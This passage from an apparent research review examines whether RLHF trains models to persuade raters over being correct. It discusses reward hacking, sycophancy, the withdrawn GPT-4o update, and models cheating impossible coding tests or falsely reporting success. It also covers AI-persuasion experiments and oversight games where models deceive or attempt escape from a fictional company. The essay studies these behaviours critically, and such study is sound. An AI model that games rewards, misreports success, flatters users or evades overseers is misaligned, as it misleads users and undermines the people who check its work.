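Chandna and colleagues then trained a policy in a repaired set-up with the general reward model. They gave both the policy and the reward model the whole story, and replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 8B so that it would fit. They also changed the prompts so that the policy reasoned before answering, whereas the original policy had given its answer first. The prompts also warned that a checker would mark any quotation that did not appear in the story.

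Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the training reward increased. The training curves in the article's appendix start lower, at 36%, probably because some early responses reached the length limit before giving an answer.

Because several things had changed at once, the researchers did another run with the new model and prompts but put the missing-context fault back. The policy again received only the start of each story, and the reward model received none of the story.

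| Run | Model and prompts | Story | Accuracy during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | Llama 2, original prompts | Mostly missing | About 52% to about 50% |
| Re-run of the original | Llama 2, original prompts | Mostly missing | Fell somewhat |
| Fault put back | Llama 3.1, new prompts | Mostly missing | Stayed near chance |
| Repaired | Llama 3.1, new prompts | Complete | 49% to 72% |

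The bottom two runs differ only in whether the models had the story, so nearly all the gain in accuracy depended on having it. The new model and prompts did little without it. This is the best evidence in the re-analysis, and it supports the obvious explanation that a policy learns to answer reading questions correctly if it can read the text and the reward model can check answers against it.

The run with the fault put back also complicates the critique. Chandna and colleagues write that the reward hacking in their simulations was "entirely due" to the missing context. If so, restoring the fault should have brought the reward hacking back. It did not, by their own definition, in which the training reward rises and accuracy falls. The missing context therefore can't have been sufficient, and the older model or the original prompts must have contributed. The researchers did not separate those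 two possibilities. They argue that the original result looks fragile in either case, since a newer model or slightly more realistic prompts were enough to remove the fall in accuracy.

Their definition is also narrower than the original claim because it requires correctness to fall. Wen and colleagues reported only that approval rose while correctness barely changed. A run in which accuracy stays near chance could still fit that pattern if the model's arguments became more convincing to human raters. No human judged the outputs of the new runs, so we don't know whether they did.

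### The original team's reply

An earlier version of the critique included a reply from the original team that the conference version omits. They said they had deliberately built the flaws into the supervision as part of what they now called a "model organism", an AI system designed to exhibit a problem so that researchers can study it. They said they had not prompted the policy to deceive, fine-tuned it on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception. They argued that an exploitable reward does not make the exploitation intentional, because ordinary preference models are exploitable too.

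They also defended the set-up as realistic. They said that many popular training tools shorten long inputs, and that although the leading AI companies could afford to train on full texts, many others could not. They also argued that a reward model without the article imitates a rater who has too little time to check a long one. In earlier research on debate, they pointed out, the judges had not seen the text either. They conceded that intention is a matter of degree and that people might disagree about what counts as intended.

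The comparison with hurried raters is partly justified. Most people would need well over ten minutes to read a passage of 5,000 tokens, and the human raters had three minutes. But they could still search the passage for a quotation, which the reward model could not do. The comparison with debate research is weaker because, as Chandna and colleagues point out, judges in the study that supplied the task-specific ratings had other sources of information, such as an opposing debater or a tool that verified quotations.

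The argument about shortened inputs is the least convincing. A company might well shorten its inputs, but it would have little reason to train a model on questions that usually can't be answered from the remaining text. "Model organism" is a fair name for what the team built, but in the paper the team had presented its set-up as a standard pipeline and contrasted it with studies that used unusual engineering to produce the behaviour.

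Experiments that openly reward persuasion show how similar the two cases are. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) rewarded Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters only for how far they shifted a listener's beliefs. With a stubborn listener, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 training steps. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) likewise reports that training models to persuade people about politics tended to make the models less accurate. A reward model without access to the story comes close to rewarding persuasion alone, even if nobody intended that. The reading result therefore belongs somewhere between intended and unintended sophistry.

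### What remains of the human result

The re-analysis does not change the raters' verdicts. Experienced readers who had the passage accepted 41.0% of one model's wrong answers before training and 65.1% afterwards. The faults in training help explain how the policy came to write such persuasive arguments, but it is still worrying that those arguments persuaded people who had three minutes to check a long text. The policy learned to write them using a reward model that was not given the passage, yet they also persuaded readers who had it.

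The result does not show how often ordinary RLHF would produce such a policy. Chandna and colleagues repeated the training in one of the three settings. They left out the task-specific reward model, but the same doubt applies to it because it was not given the story either. They lacked the computing resources to test more, since each run with complete stories occupied eight high-end processors for about three days.

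Their repaired policy still got 28% of the questions wrong, and the repaired run does not rule out that those wrong answers became more convincing during training. Suppose the false positive rate had risen as much as in the original experiment with the general reward model, from 46.7% to 70.2%. Raters would then have accepted about 24 wrong answers per 100 questions before training and only 20 afterwards, even though they would have become more likely to believe any given wrong answer.

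The programming result has held up better, partly because nobody has examined it as closely. Chandna and colleagues found that the experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. They suggest the token limit might have encouraged dense programs, which are harder for people to check. They evaluated the published starting model and got 35% accuracy, similar to the original figure, but did not retrain it. In the longer version of their critique, they say they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect.

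The control trained on true correctness probably used the same length limits. If so, it is further evidence that those limits alone did not make raters accept many more wrong programs. The two-test reward is a more plausible cause, because it gave full marks to programs that handled easy cases but failed on hard ones, and the raters mostly tried easy cases. This is good evidence that optimising for one superficial check produces work that passes other superficial checks. It is weaker evidence about learning from human ratings, because real raters also read the code. A reward model trained on their verdicts might have penalised tangled code, which the two-test reward ignored.

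### Later experiments with AI judges

Nobody appears to have repeated the human study, either with the original models or with current ones. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a partly similar result. After RLHF, more than 80% of its model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, while unverified claims and true but misleading statements became more common on a benchmark of marketplace conversations. But the study measured misleading language rather than wrong answers, so it does not test whether approval rose without a rise in correctness. The closest follow-ups do test that, using AI judges in place of people.

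Zhou showed the policy and the judge each school mathematics problem in full, so missing context cannot explain the results. Over two rounds of training on the judge's verdicts, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou used the same algorithm and data but rewarded true correctness, accuracy rose by three percentage points and the gap between the judge's verdicts and the truth barely changed.

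However, Zhou's policy was also handicapped, because it had to answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning. Zhou chose this format to keep accuracy low. With step-by-step reasoning, the policies started at 76% to 88% accuracy, and the gap after training was only about 9 to 13 percentage points. This fits the critics' view that a policy learns to persuade mainly when it can't easily answer correctly.

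*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking* comes closer to answering them. Its policies had 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, were given complete problems and wrote out their working. Across 12 pairings of policy and judge, training on the judge's approval never raised average accuracy on new problems by more than four percentage points. The judge's acceptance rate rose in all 11 pairings where the study recorded it. In one of them, the larger policy began and ended at 61% accuracy while the judge's acceptance rate rose from 66% to 78%.

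When the same policy was trained on true correctness, its accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so it could have learned to be right more often, but training on approval did not produce that improvement. The contrast is modest, since a few individual runs under a judge's reward gained more than 5.4 points, and the smaller policy made no detectable gain under either reward.

These studies make it harder to blame the whole effect on missing context, but an AI judge may miss different errors than a person would. In one problem from *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking*, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. The larger policy correctly worked out that they drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31, and a 7-billion-parameter judge accepted it. A person with three minutes to check would probably have added the numbers again and got 41.

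## Whether raters reward style and persuasion over accuracy

The arguments that misled Wen and colleagues' raters were wrong, but they were consistent and seemed well supported. People like these qualities in correct answers too, and someone who picks the clearer of two correct explanations has made no mistake. The preference becomes a problem when raters give style more weight than correctness, or when every answer is wrong, so they can't choose by correctness.

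The Bradley-Terry formula illustrates the difference. Suppose raters value correctness at one point and polish at a quarter of a point. They then prefer a plain correct answer to a polished wrong one 68% of the time, compared with 73% if polish counted for nothing. When both answers are wrong and differ only in polish, raters prefer the polished one 56% of the time. As in the earlier worked example, a mild preference for polish therefore matters most on questions the model cannot answer.

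### Separating style from substance in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena users vote between two models' replies, and the site ranks the models by fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to the votes. LMSYS, which ran the site, tried to explain in *Does style matter?* (2024) why GPT-4o-mini, a small model, ranked so high and the Claude models ranked lower than many people expected.

The researchers added four features to the formula: the length of each reply and its numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. For each feature, they divided the difference between the two replies by their total, so a gap of 20 tokens counts as 0.02 between replies of 500 and 520 tokens but 0.33 between replies of 20 and 40. A regression then estimated the models' scores and the features' weights together. If longer replies win more often than the models' strength would predict, length gets a positive weight and the scores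 of models that write long replies fall.

Length had by far the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If the weights are per standard deviation, as is usual after this kind of normalisation, a reply one standard deviation longer than its rival would win about 56% of votes between equally strong models. That advantage is modest in any single vote, but it was enough to move some models a long way in the rankings.

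| Model | Overall rank | Overall, style controlled | Rank on hard prompts | Hard prompts, style controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 | 14 | 7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 | 5 | 13 |

The leader kept its place, so style did not account for the whole ranking. The small models fell furthest, though style was not the only reason for their success. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, which examined individual votes, noted that GPT-4o-mini often wrote in lists with many line breaks, but also that Claude refused too many requests. Voters who mark down a refusal are judging substance, and the regression had no feature for refusals.

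*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, a later analysis by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, also measured tone, using a language model to sort replies into five categories from very negative to very positive. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Emojis had almost no effect once the regression accounted for tone and formatting. Very negative replies also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them and prefer replies that do.

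Both analyses are observational. LMSYS points out that a step-by-step explanation can make a reply both longer and better, in which case the regression would attribute an improvement in substance to style. The Arena also doesn't have reference answers, so its votes show that length and warmth correlate with winning, but not how often voters preferred a wrong answer to a right one.

### The Arena version of Llama 4

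Voters' tastes matter more once a developer optimises for them. In April 2025, LMArena, the platform behind Chatbot Arena, complained that Meta should have made it clearer that one of its entries was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Willison (2025) quotes both this statement and Meta's launch announcement for Llama 4 Maverick, which gave an Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". That version was different from the one the public could download.

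LMArena released more than 2,000 of the contested comparisons. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests but struggle* (2025), the experimental model's replies were consistently longer and more heavily formatted than its rivals' and often included emoticons. Its rank fell when Chen and colleagues controlled for style and tone. The public version did much worse with voters, and AiNews reported that older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, outperformed it.

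Meta replied that it experiments with many versions of its models. Despite its title, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that the rules did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled this one experimental. An appendix to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) lists more than a dozen private Arena entries that it attributes to Meta. A developer who tests many variants on the same voters and keeps the most popular is optimising for their votes, even without training on those votes.

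The dispute shows that tuning for voters' tastes can greatly change a model's rank, but not that voters accepted more errors. The published comparisons record which reply people preferred, and the two versions of Maverick may have differed in more than style.

### What reward models learn about style

Reward models also learn these preferences, and attempts to remove them can overcorrect. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five public reward models, including the one that led a standard ranking at the time.

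To measure the effect of length, they collected a correct and a wrong solution to each of a set of school mathematics problems, both usually under 200 words. They then had a language model pad the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. A sound reward model should prefer the correct solution equally often whether or not that solution is padded. The oldest of the five reward models did no better than chance when the correct solution was unpadded but usually chose it when it was padded, so it was mostly rewarding length. Several newer reward models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove this preference, instead penalised padding and sometimes scored a short wrong solution above a long correct one.

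All five reward models also favored confidence. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of correct answers, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Wrong answers scored higher when stated flatly than when hedged. This is a bad incentive for a policy that is often wrong, because it would get a higher reward by not expressing uncertainty.

Agreement with the user was harder to deal with. The researchers selected questions on which a reward model gave the right answer the highest score, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models then favoured the user's wrong answer in roughly 24% to 63% of cases. The older model did worst, but one of the newer ones was almost as bad, at 58%.

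Some of these faults were easy to reduce. For hedging, Fein and colleagues found the difference between the reward model's average internal activations for hedged and unhedged answers, and treated it as a direction. They then removed the part of each answer's activations that lay along that direction before the model computed its score. The same method reduced the effects of length. Applying all the corrections together lowered accuracy on a general benchmark only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

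The method could not reduce agreement with mistaken users without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other problems. A user's opinion is often good evidence about the answer, so a reward model that ignored it completely would lose useful information. Fein and colleagues did not train any policies, so their results show which faults would earn a reward but not how readily a policy would learn them.

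### How training amplifies agreement

The next link in the chain is a matter of mathematics. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, define sycophancy as endorsing a false belief that the user has expressed or implied. They start from the standard description of what RLHF would produce with perfect optimisation:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(βr)

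Here r is the answer's reward and β is the optimisation pressure. From this they prove that training makes sycophancy more common exactly when agreement is positively correlated with e^(βr) among the original model's answers. Under weak pressure, the condition simplifies to agreeing answers having a higher average reward than correcting ones.

Suppose every answer that agrees with a mistaken user scores one point more than every answer that corrects them, and the original model agrees 20% of the time. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^β, so the model agrees 40% of the time with β = 1 and 65% of the time with β = 2. If the original model agreed only 1% of the time, β = 1 would raise that to just under 3%. A model that rarely agrees with mistaken users before this training therefore has some protection, because training has few examples of agreement to reinforce.

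A majority of raters favouring agreement is not enough to produce this effect. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the effect depends on the average log-odds across pairs of agreeing and correcting answers, so a few heavy losses can outweigh many narrow wins. If an agreeing answer wins 60% of votes in nine pairs out of ten but only 1% in the tenth, the average is slightly negative. Raters who slightly prefer agreement most of the time but strongly reject the worst cases could therefore train a model to agree less. Under strong optimisation pressure, training can still make the model agree more if a handful of agreeing answers score extremely well.

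Shapira and colleagues then measured how often real reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions on which the user had expressed a mistaken view, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. The agreeing replies had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Generating more replies and keeping the one with the highest reward made agreement with the user's mistake more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

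The researchers had instructed the model to agree or disagree, so these replies may differ from what it would write without that instruction. They also derive a penalty for agreeing with false beliefs, which is the smallest change to the reward that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. They did not test the penalty, and it needs a reliable way to detect agreement, which a model might learn to evade during training.

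### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Something similar happened in a product in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how this happened.

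The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI thought that this and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial when tested alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI had said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it "focused too much on short-term feedback". It called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs data.

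The checks before release failed. Automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to decide on release measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company weighed this against the favourable results and released the update. It later described that decision as "the wrong call".

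This is good evidence that approval can mislead a developer with ample resources, but weaker evidence that people could not see the problem. Some experts sensed it before release, and within two days of the full release OpenAI had concluded from early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, that something was wrong. Users therefore helped reveal the problem, even though their ratings had probably contributed to it. But a fawning tone is easy to notice once people start comparing conversations, and a subtle bug in a program would have taken longer to find.

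OpenAI said afterwards that it would treat sycophancy and similar faults as reasons to block a release, even when tests with users looked good. This would give expert judgement more weight relative to user approval, but it can work only for faults that experts notice.

### Users and annotators

The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT and the votes in Chatbot Arena come from users, who mostly judge replies to their own questions. Paid annotators usually judge replies to questions somebody else wrote. Chandna and colleagues stressed that developers can select, instruct and check annotators, but who wrote the question may also matter.

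Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why a rater might prefer an answer that agrees with a mistaken user. The answer may feel kinder, which could sway any rater, or the rater may share the mistaken belief and so think the answer is correct. People who rate replies to their own questions always hold the beliefs behind those questions, while independent annotators may not. The researchers therefore conjecture that models become more sycophantic when the people who wrote the prompts also rate the replies. They have not tested this, but a fairly simple experiment would be to have both prompt writers and other people rate the same replies, then train a reward model on each set of ratings.

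The conjecture does not imply that annotators are better judges than users in general. A user knows what they wanted, and may find out whether the advice worked or the program ran. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. An annotator with a few minutes and no stake in the answer has neither advantage. Payment and selection do not guarantee accuracy either, since the raters who accepted so many wrong answers in Wen and colleagues' experiment were paid, and earned more for being right. The GPT-4o episode shows how users' ratings can go wrong, but annotators' ratings may go wrong in different ways.

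### From liking a style to believing an error

A few studies come closer to testing whether style makes people accept false information. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models compare answers with deliberately introduced flaws. They concluded that the ratings were too lenient towards factual errors. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that Liao and Sundar, at Penn State University, found that people were more likely to trust a chatbot the more conversational it was, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". Liao and Sundar's explanation is that people habitually distrust machines, and a conversational manner seems to weaken that distrust.

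Style can also affect how often a model is wrong. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher retrained five models to sound warmer. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want to hear* (2026) reports that the warm versions made significantly more factual errors and agreed more often with users' false beliefs. Rewarding warmth may therefore reduce accuracy even if every rater would have preferred the correct answer. Together, the Penn State and Oxford results suggest that a friendlier chatbot makes more mistakes and that people are more willing to believe those mistakes.

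### Persuading people of things that are false

Experiments on persuasion go further, because they measure changes in what people believe. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with a model the researchers had told to argue for or against it. In the first, second and fourth experiments, the instructions also allowed the model to invent evidence. Automated fact-checking classed 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false.

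| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

When GPT-4o was not told to be accurate, it moved people towards a mostly false conclusion about as far, on average, as it moved them away from one. But large changes favoured the truth in the first experiment, where 16% of people who heard the case against a theory changed their rating by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

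Instructing the model to be accurate cut the effect of arguing for a theory by nearly two-thirds. This was partly because the model refused to argue for the theory in about 15% of those conversations, or began to present facts and ended up arguing against it. When it complied, it made few false claims but kept 64% of the standard model's effect by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out their context. A rater who checked such an argument sentence by sentence might find nothing to object to. This third experiment was exploratory, since the researchers had not preregistered it separately, but the contrast is large.

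Unlike the other three models in the last experiment, GPT-5.2 usually argued against the conspiracy theory it was asked to promote, even without an instruction to be accurate. It complied with the request in only about a fifth of conversations and lowered belief in the theory by 14 points on average. Developers can evidently build a model that resists being used in this way, but this does not show that the model would resist a training reward that favoured misleading people.

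Participants' ratings of the models are more directly relevant to RLHF. In the first two experiments, people rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger, more informative and less adversarial than the arguments against them. The strength ratings in the first experiment were 4.11 and 3.84 on a five-point scale. If a developer had used those ratings as a reward, training would have favoured the misleading arguments. But when Costello and colleagues pooled all four experiments and counted only conversations in which the model followed its instructions, participants rated the models that argued against the theories slightly higher, so the direction of the effect is uncertain.

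Participants in these experiments were not asked to find errors. They chose a topic they were already undecided about, discussed it for five to ten minutes, and received no extra pay for reaching the truth. A rise in belief from 55 to 69 is a real change of mind, but not a false positive. People also seem to be more careful when their judgement will be public. In the fourth experiment, arguing against a theory reduced the share of participants willing to post in support of it by 24 percentage points, whereas no model that argued for a theory raised that share by more than about nine points.

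### The advantage of saying more

False arguments may work so well because of their quantity. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 text conversations. In the first experiment, each persuader tried to win support for a position on UK policy. The models moved opinion 8.2 percentage points further than ordinary people did and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who had chosen the topics and been paid to research them.

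A model's typical reply was 294 words long and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The researchers therefore ran a version in which the models had to roughly match the debaters' reply length and speed. The models' advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero, and the number of checkable factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Participants rated the limited models' arguments as weaker and less informative, but their ratings for enjoyment and for feeling understood fell only about half as much.

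Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Participants were also very poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up.

The limit on length and speed provides good experimental evidence, but it changed several things at once, so it cannot show that the number of claims caused the whole effect. Hackenburg and colleagues list several possible mechanisms and do not choose between them. Each claim might persuade a little, a longer list might be more likely to include an argument that appeals to a given person, or people might take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong.

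Either way, this complicates the Chatbot Arena finding that length was the dominant feature of style. Longer replies usually contain more claims, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words. Some of what LMSYS counted as style may therefore be a preference for information, which would be sensible if people could tell which information was true. That is difficult, because checking the 37 claims in a typical conversation would take 37 minutes at a minute per claim, and the conversation itself lasted about 14 minutes.

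### Telling a model to persuade and training it to

In all these conversations the models were following instructions to persuade, so the results show what persuasion can achieve, but not whether a model would take it up because approval rewarded it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, the 2025 study by Hackenburg and others, comes closer to answering that question. It found that training models to persuade tended to make them less accurate. The study covered 19 models and more than 42,000 people in the UK, according to *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026). Conversations moved opinions by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. Training a model to persuade affected its persuasiveness more than its size did, and telling it to pack in information persuaded people more than tailoring the argument to them.

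But the researchers were trying to make the models persuasive. How much ordinary RLHF does the same depends on how often raters who cannot judge an answer's accuracy approve it because it is persuasive.

### From the laboratory to the rater's desk

Some researchers doubt that persuasion in experiments will have much effect outside them. Simon argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. People in experiments are paid to talk to a chatbot, while most voters ignore most political messages. Simon cites an estimate that, including the cost of reaching people, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, which is cheaper than the $100 for traditional campaigning, but not radically so.

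Hackenburg and colleagues add further reasons for doubt. When they contacted participants again five to ten months after the conversations, the models' effect on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. In a separate experiment, a model persuaded people to give more real money to charity than professional fundraisers did, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

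These are strong objections to predictions of mass manipulation, but they are much less reassuring about RLHF, because the conditions that are hard to reproduce in politics are normal in rating work. Raters are paid to give the model their attention, and it doesn't matter if they change their minds next month, because training has already used their ratings.

Raters have a different task from the participants in the persuasion experiments. They look for mistakes, often with source material in front of them, and a developer can pay them for accuracy. The experiments hardly tested how much this helps, but they do show that people respond to corrections. After the conversations in which a model had promoted a conspiracy theory, Costello and colleagues had a second model rebut its false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to about six points below its level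 before the original conversation. The second model was given the whole conversation and the information that the first had been told to mislead. The participants had also just read a notice saying that they had probably been misled, a warning that a rater looking at a new answer doesn't get.

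## Whether evaluator error grows with task difficulty and model capability

Task difficulty, the capability gap between model and rater, and optimisation pressure can each lead raters to accept more wrong answers. The three often rise together, so a rising error rate alone doesn't show which of them caused it.

Few studies vary more than one of optimisation pressure, task difficulty and the capability gap, and none appears to vary all three with human evaluators. Wen and colleagues provide the human evidence on optimisation pressure, comparing the same model before and after training. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking* also varied the policy and the judge, but its judges were AI models. On difficulty, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people could spot wrong answers to easier and harder questions. The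 evidence on the capability gap comes almost entirely from AI evaluators. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) had models of different strengths oversee one another in four games, and *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) varied problem difficulty and model strength.

### Harder tasks

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected models' answers to questions in addition, anagrams, geography, science and text reformatting. They rated each question's difficulty from 0 to 100, estimating the percentage of ordinary people who would get it wrong. Participants then judged whether answers were correct, incorrect or evasive, or said they were unsure. The models made more mistakes on harder questions, but participants did not reject more of the answers to those questions. The only questions on which participants rarely accepted wrong answers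 were easy additions and anagrams from a wider range of difficulty, which are simple to check because anyone can compare the letters.

More errors therefore reach users as tasks get harder, but people do not necessarily get worse at spotting each one. Suppose they accept half of all wrong answers at every level of difficulty. If the model's error rate rises from 10% to 60%, accepted errors rise from 5 to 30 per 100 answers, while the false positive rate stays at 50%. The participants were also mostly non-experts, and the newest model was GPT-4.

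Zhou, Xu and colleagues could separate the effects of task difficulty and model capability. They had 15 models solve about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and then had each model judge answers from all 15 without an answer key. A problem counted as hard if few of the models could solve it. On harder problems, the AI judges rejected more of the correct answers, but the share of wrong answers they caught showed no consistent trend. The judges tended to solve the problem themselves and compare their answer with the one they were judging. In 39% of the cases where they rejected a correct answer to a hard problem, their written reasoning contained a mistake in their own solution.

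For these judges, harder tasks mainly raised the false negative rate, and false negatives usually do less damage in training than false positives. But difficulty also changes what the policy produces. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' evaluations on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These results fit Chandna and colleagues' point that a policy that cannot succeed may be able to raise its reward only by appearing to succeed.

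### More capable models

The capability of the model under review had a much clearer effect on false positives. Zhou, Xu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B judge wrong mathematics answers from two models. It detected 68% of the errors from Llama 3.1 8B but 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B, the fall that Gupta and Joshi report. The comparison used only problems on which every model had given at least one wrong answer, so the stronger model's errors did not simply come from a harder set of problems.

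The researchers found that weaker models more often contradicted themselves or made other surface errors. A stronger model might overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake to a wrong solution. Wen and colleagues' trained policy also contradicted itself less, but nobody had trained these models to persuade this judge, so greater capability can apparently make errors harder to catch even without such training.

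A drop in detection this large could cancel the benefit of a better model. Suppose a weaker model gets 50 of 100 problems wrong and the judge catches 68% of the errors, leaving 16 undetected. If a stronger model gets only 20 wrong but the judge catches 17% of the errors, nearly 17 go undetected. The user would see far fewer rejections but about as many undetected errors.

But the size of the fall is uncertain. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same developer, and there is evidence that AI judges favour models similar to themselves. Grading mistakes could also contribute, because a strong model makes few real errors, so a larger share of its answers marked wrong may be right. The models also differed in training as well as capability. Still, the same pattern appeared with nearly every judge and in all three subjects, so these problems are unlikely to explain the whole fall.

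On problems of medium difficulty, a judge's accuracy closely tracked its own ability to solve them. On hard mathematics problems, accuracy levelled off at about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. When the answers came from strong models, replacing a 7-billion-parameter judge with GPT-4o helped little.

The evidence on human evaluators is only indirect. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues found that early models often failed by avoiding the question or producing text that was not an answer. Larger models, and models tuned to follow instructions, more often gave plausible wrong answers, which are harder to spot because someone has to check them. The comparison does not isolate the effect of optimising for approval, because some of the models were trained on human feedback and others only on examples of completed tasks.

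### Four games between overseer and overseen

Engels and colleagues treat oversight as a contest between an overseer and a system that tries to get past it. They rate both sides with Elo scores, which chess players use for their rankings. Each model receives two scores in each game, one for playing the overseer and one for playing the overseen system. If these scores are E_G for the overseer and E_H for its opponent, the overseer wins with probability

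p = 1/(1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

An overseer with an equal score wins 50% of the time, one 200 points behind wins 24% of the time, and one 400 points behind wins 9.1% of the time.

These scores measure skill at one game, whereas a capability gap usually means a difference in general ability. The researchers used Chatbot Arena scores to measure general ability, even though voters there also reward length and formatting. They then modelled the link between general ability and game skill as a line with up to three straight parts. Models too weak to play all get the same low game score. Above that threshold, the score rises steadily with ability until the model plays perfectly, then stays flat. A simple counting game, in which players take turns to add between 1 and 4 and the first to reach 21 wins, roughly followed this pattern.

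The slope of the middle part shows how much performance in a given role improves with each extra point of general ability. If both sides gain the same amount of general ability, the side with the steeper slope improves more in its role.

| Game | Overseer's score as ability rises | Overseen system's score as ability rises | Overseer's success at a 400-point gap in general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
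| Debate | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Rises faster | Rises | 13.5% |
| Adversarial code | Nearly flat | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

The slopes differ because ability helps in different ways in each game. In debate, the overseer is the judge, and a more capable debater on the wrong side also faces a more capable opponent. In Mafia, a party game in which five villagers try to identify a hidden killer, greater ability improved detection more than deception. In the wargame, one model tries to escape from a fictional AI company while another tries to stop it. Stronger models playing the escaping AI used much the same strategies as weaker ones, which may be why they won no more often.

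In the adversarial-code game, stronger models won more often because more of their entries satisfied the rules. A valid entry was no more likely to get past the overseer if a stronger model had written it. The steep slope therefore does not show that errors became harder to detect, although they did in the study by Zhou, Xu and colleagues.

The success rates need even more caution. A debate judge who guesses is right half the time, so the 51.7% rate for debate is barely better than chance, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. All four rates also assume that the overseer uses the best number of intermediate steps. The rates are for a gap of 400 Arena points, but the models' scores ranged only from 1103 to 1377, so the estimates depend on extending the fitted lines beyond the data. The researchers also instructed the models to deceive, whereas a policy in RLHF would have to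 learn deception from its reward. They suggest RLHF as a setting for testing the framework next.

### Several small steps instead of one large one

An overseer too weak to supervise a system directly could supervise a slightly stronger model, which would then supervise a stronger one still. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Each step is easier than supervising the system directly, but every step has to succeed.

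Suppose that a point of general ability is worth one point in the game for both sides, so both slopes are 1. Let G be the gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final system, D the final system's lead in the game itself, and n the number of equal steps. At every step, the overseen model leads its overseer in the game by D − G + G/n points. Since all n steps must succeed, the overall chance of success is

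(1 + 10^((D − G + G/n)/400))^(−n).

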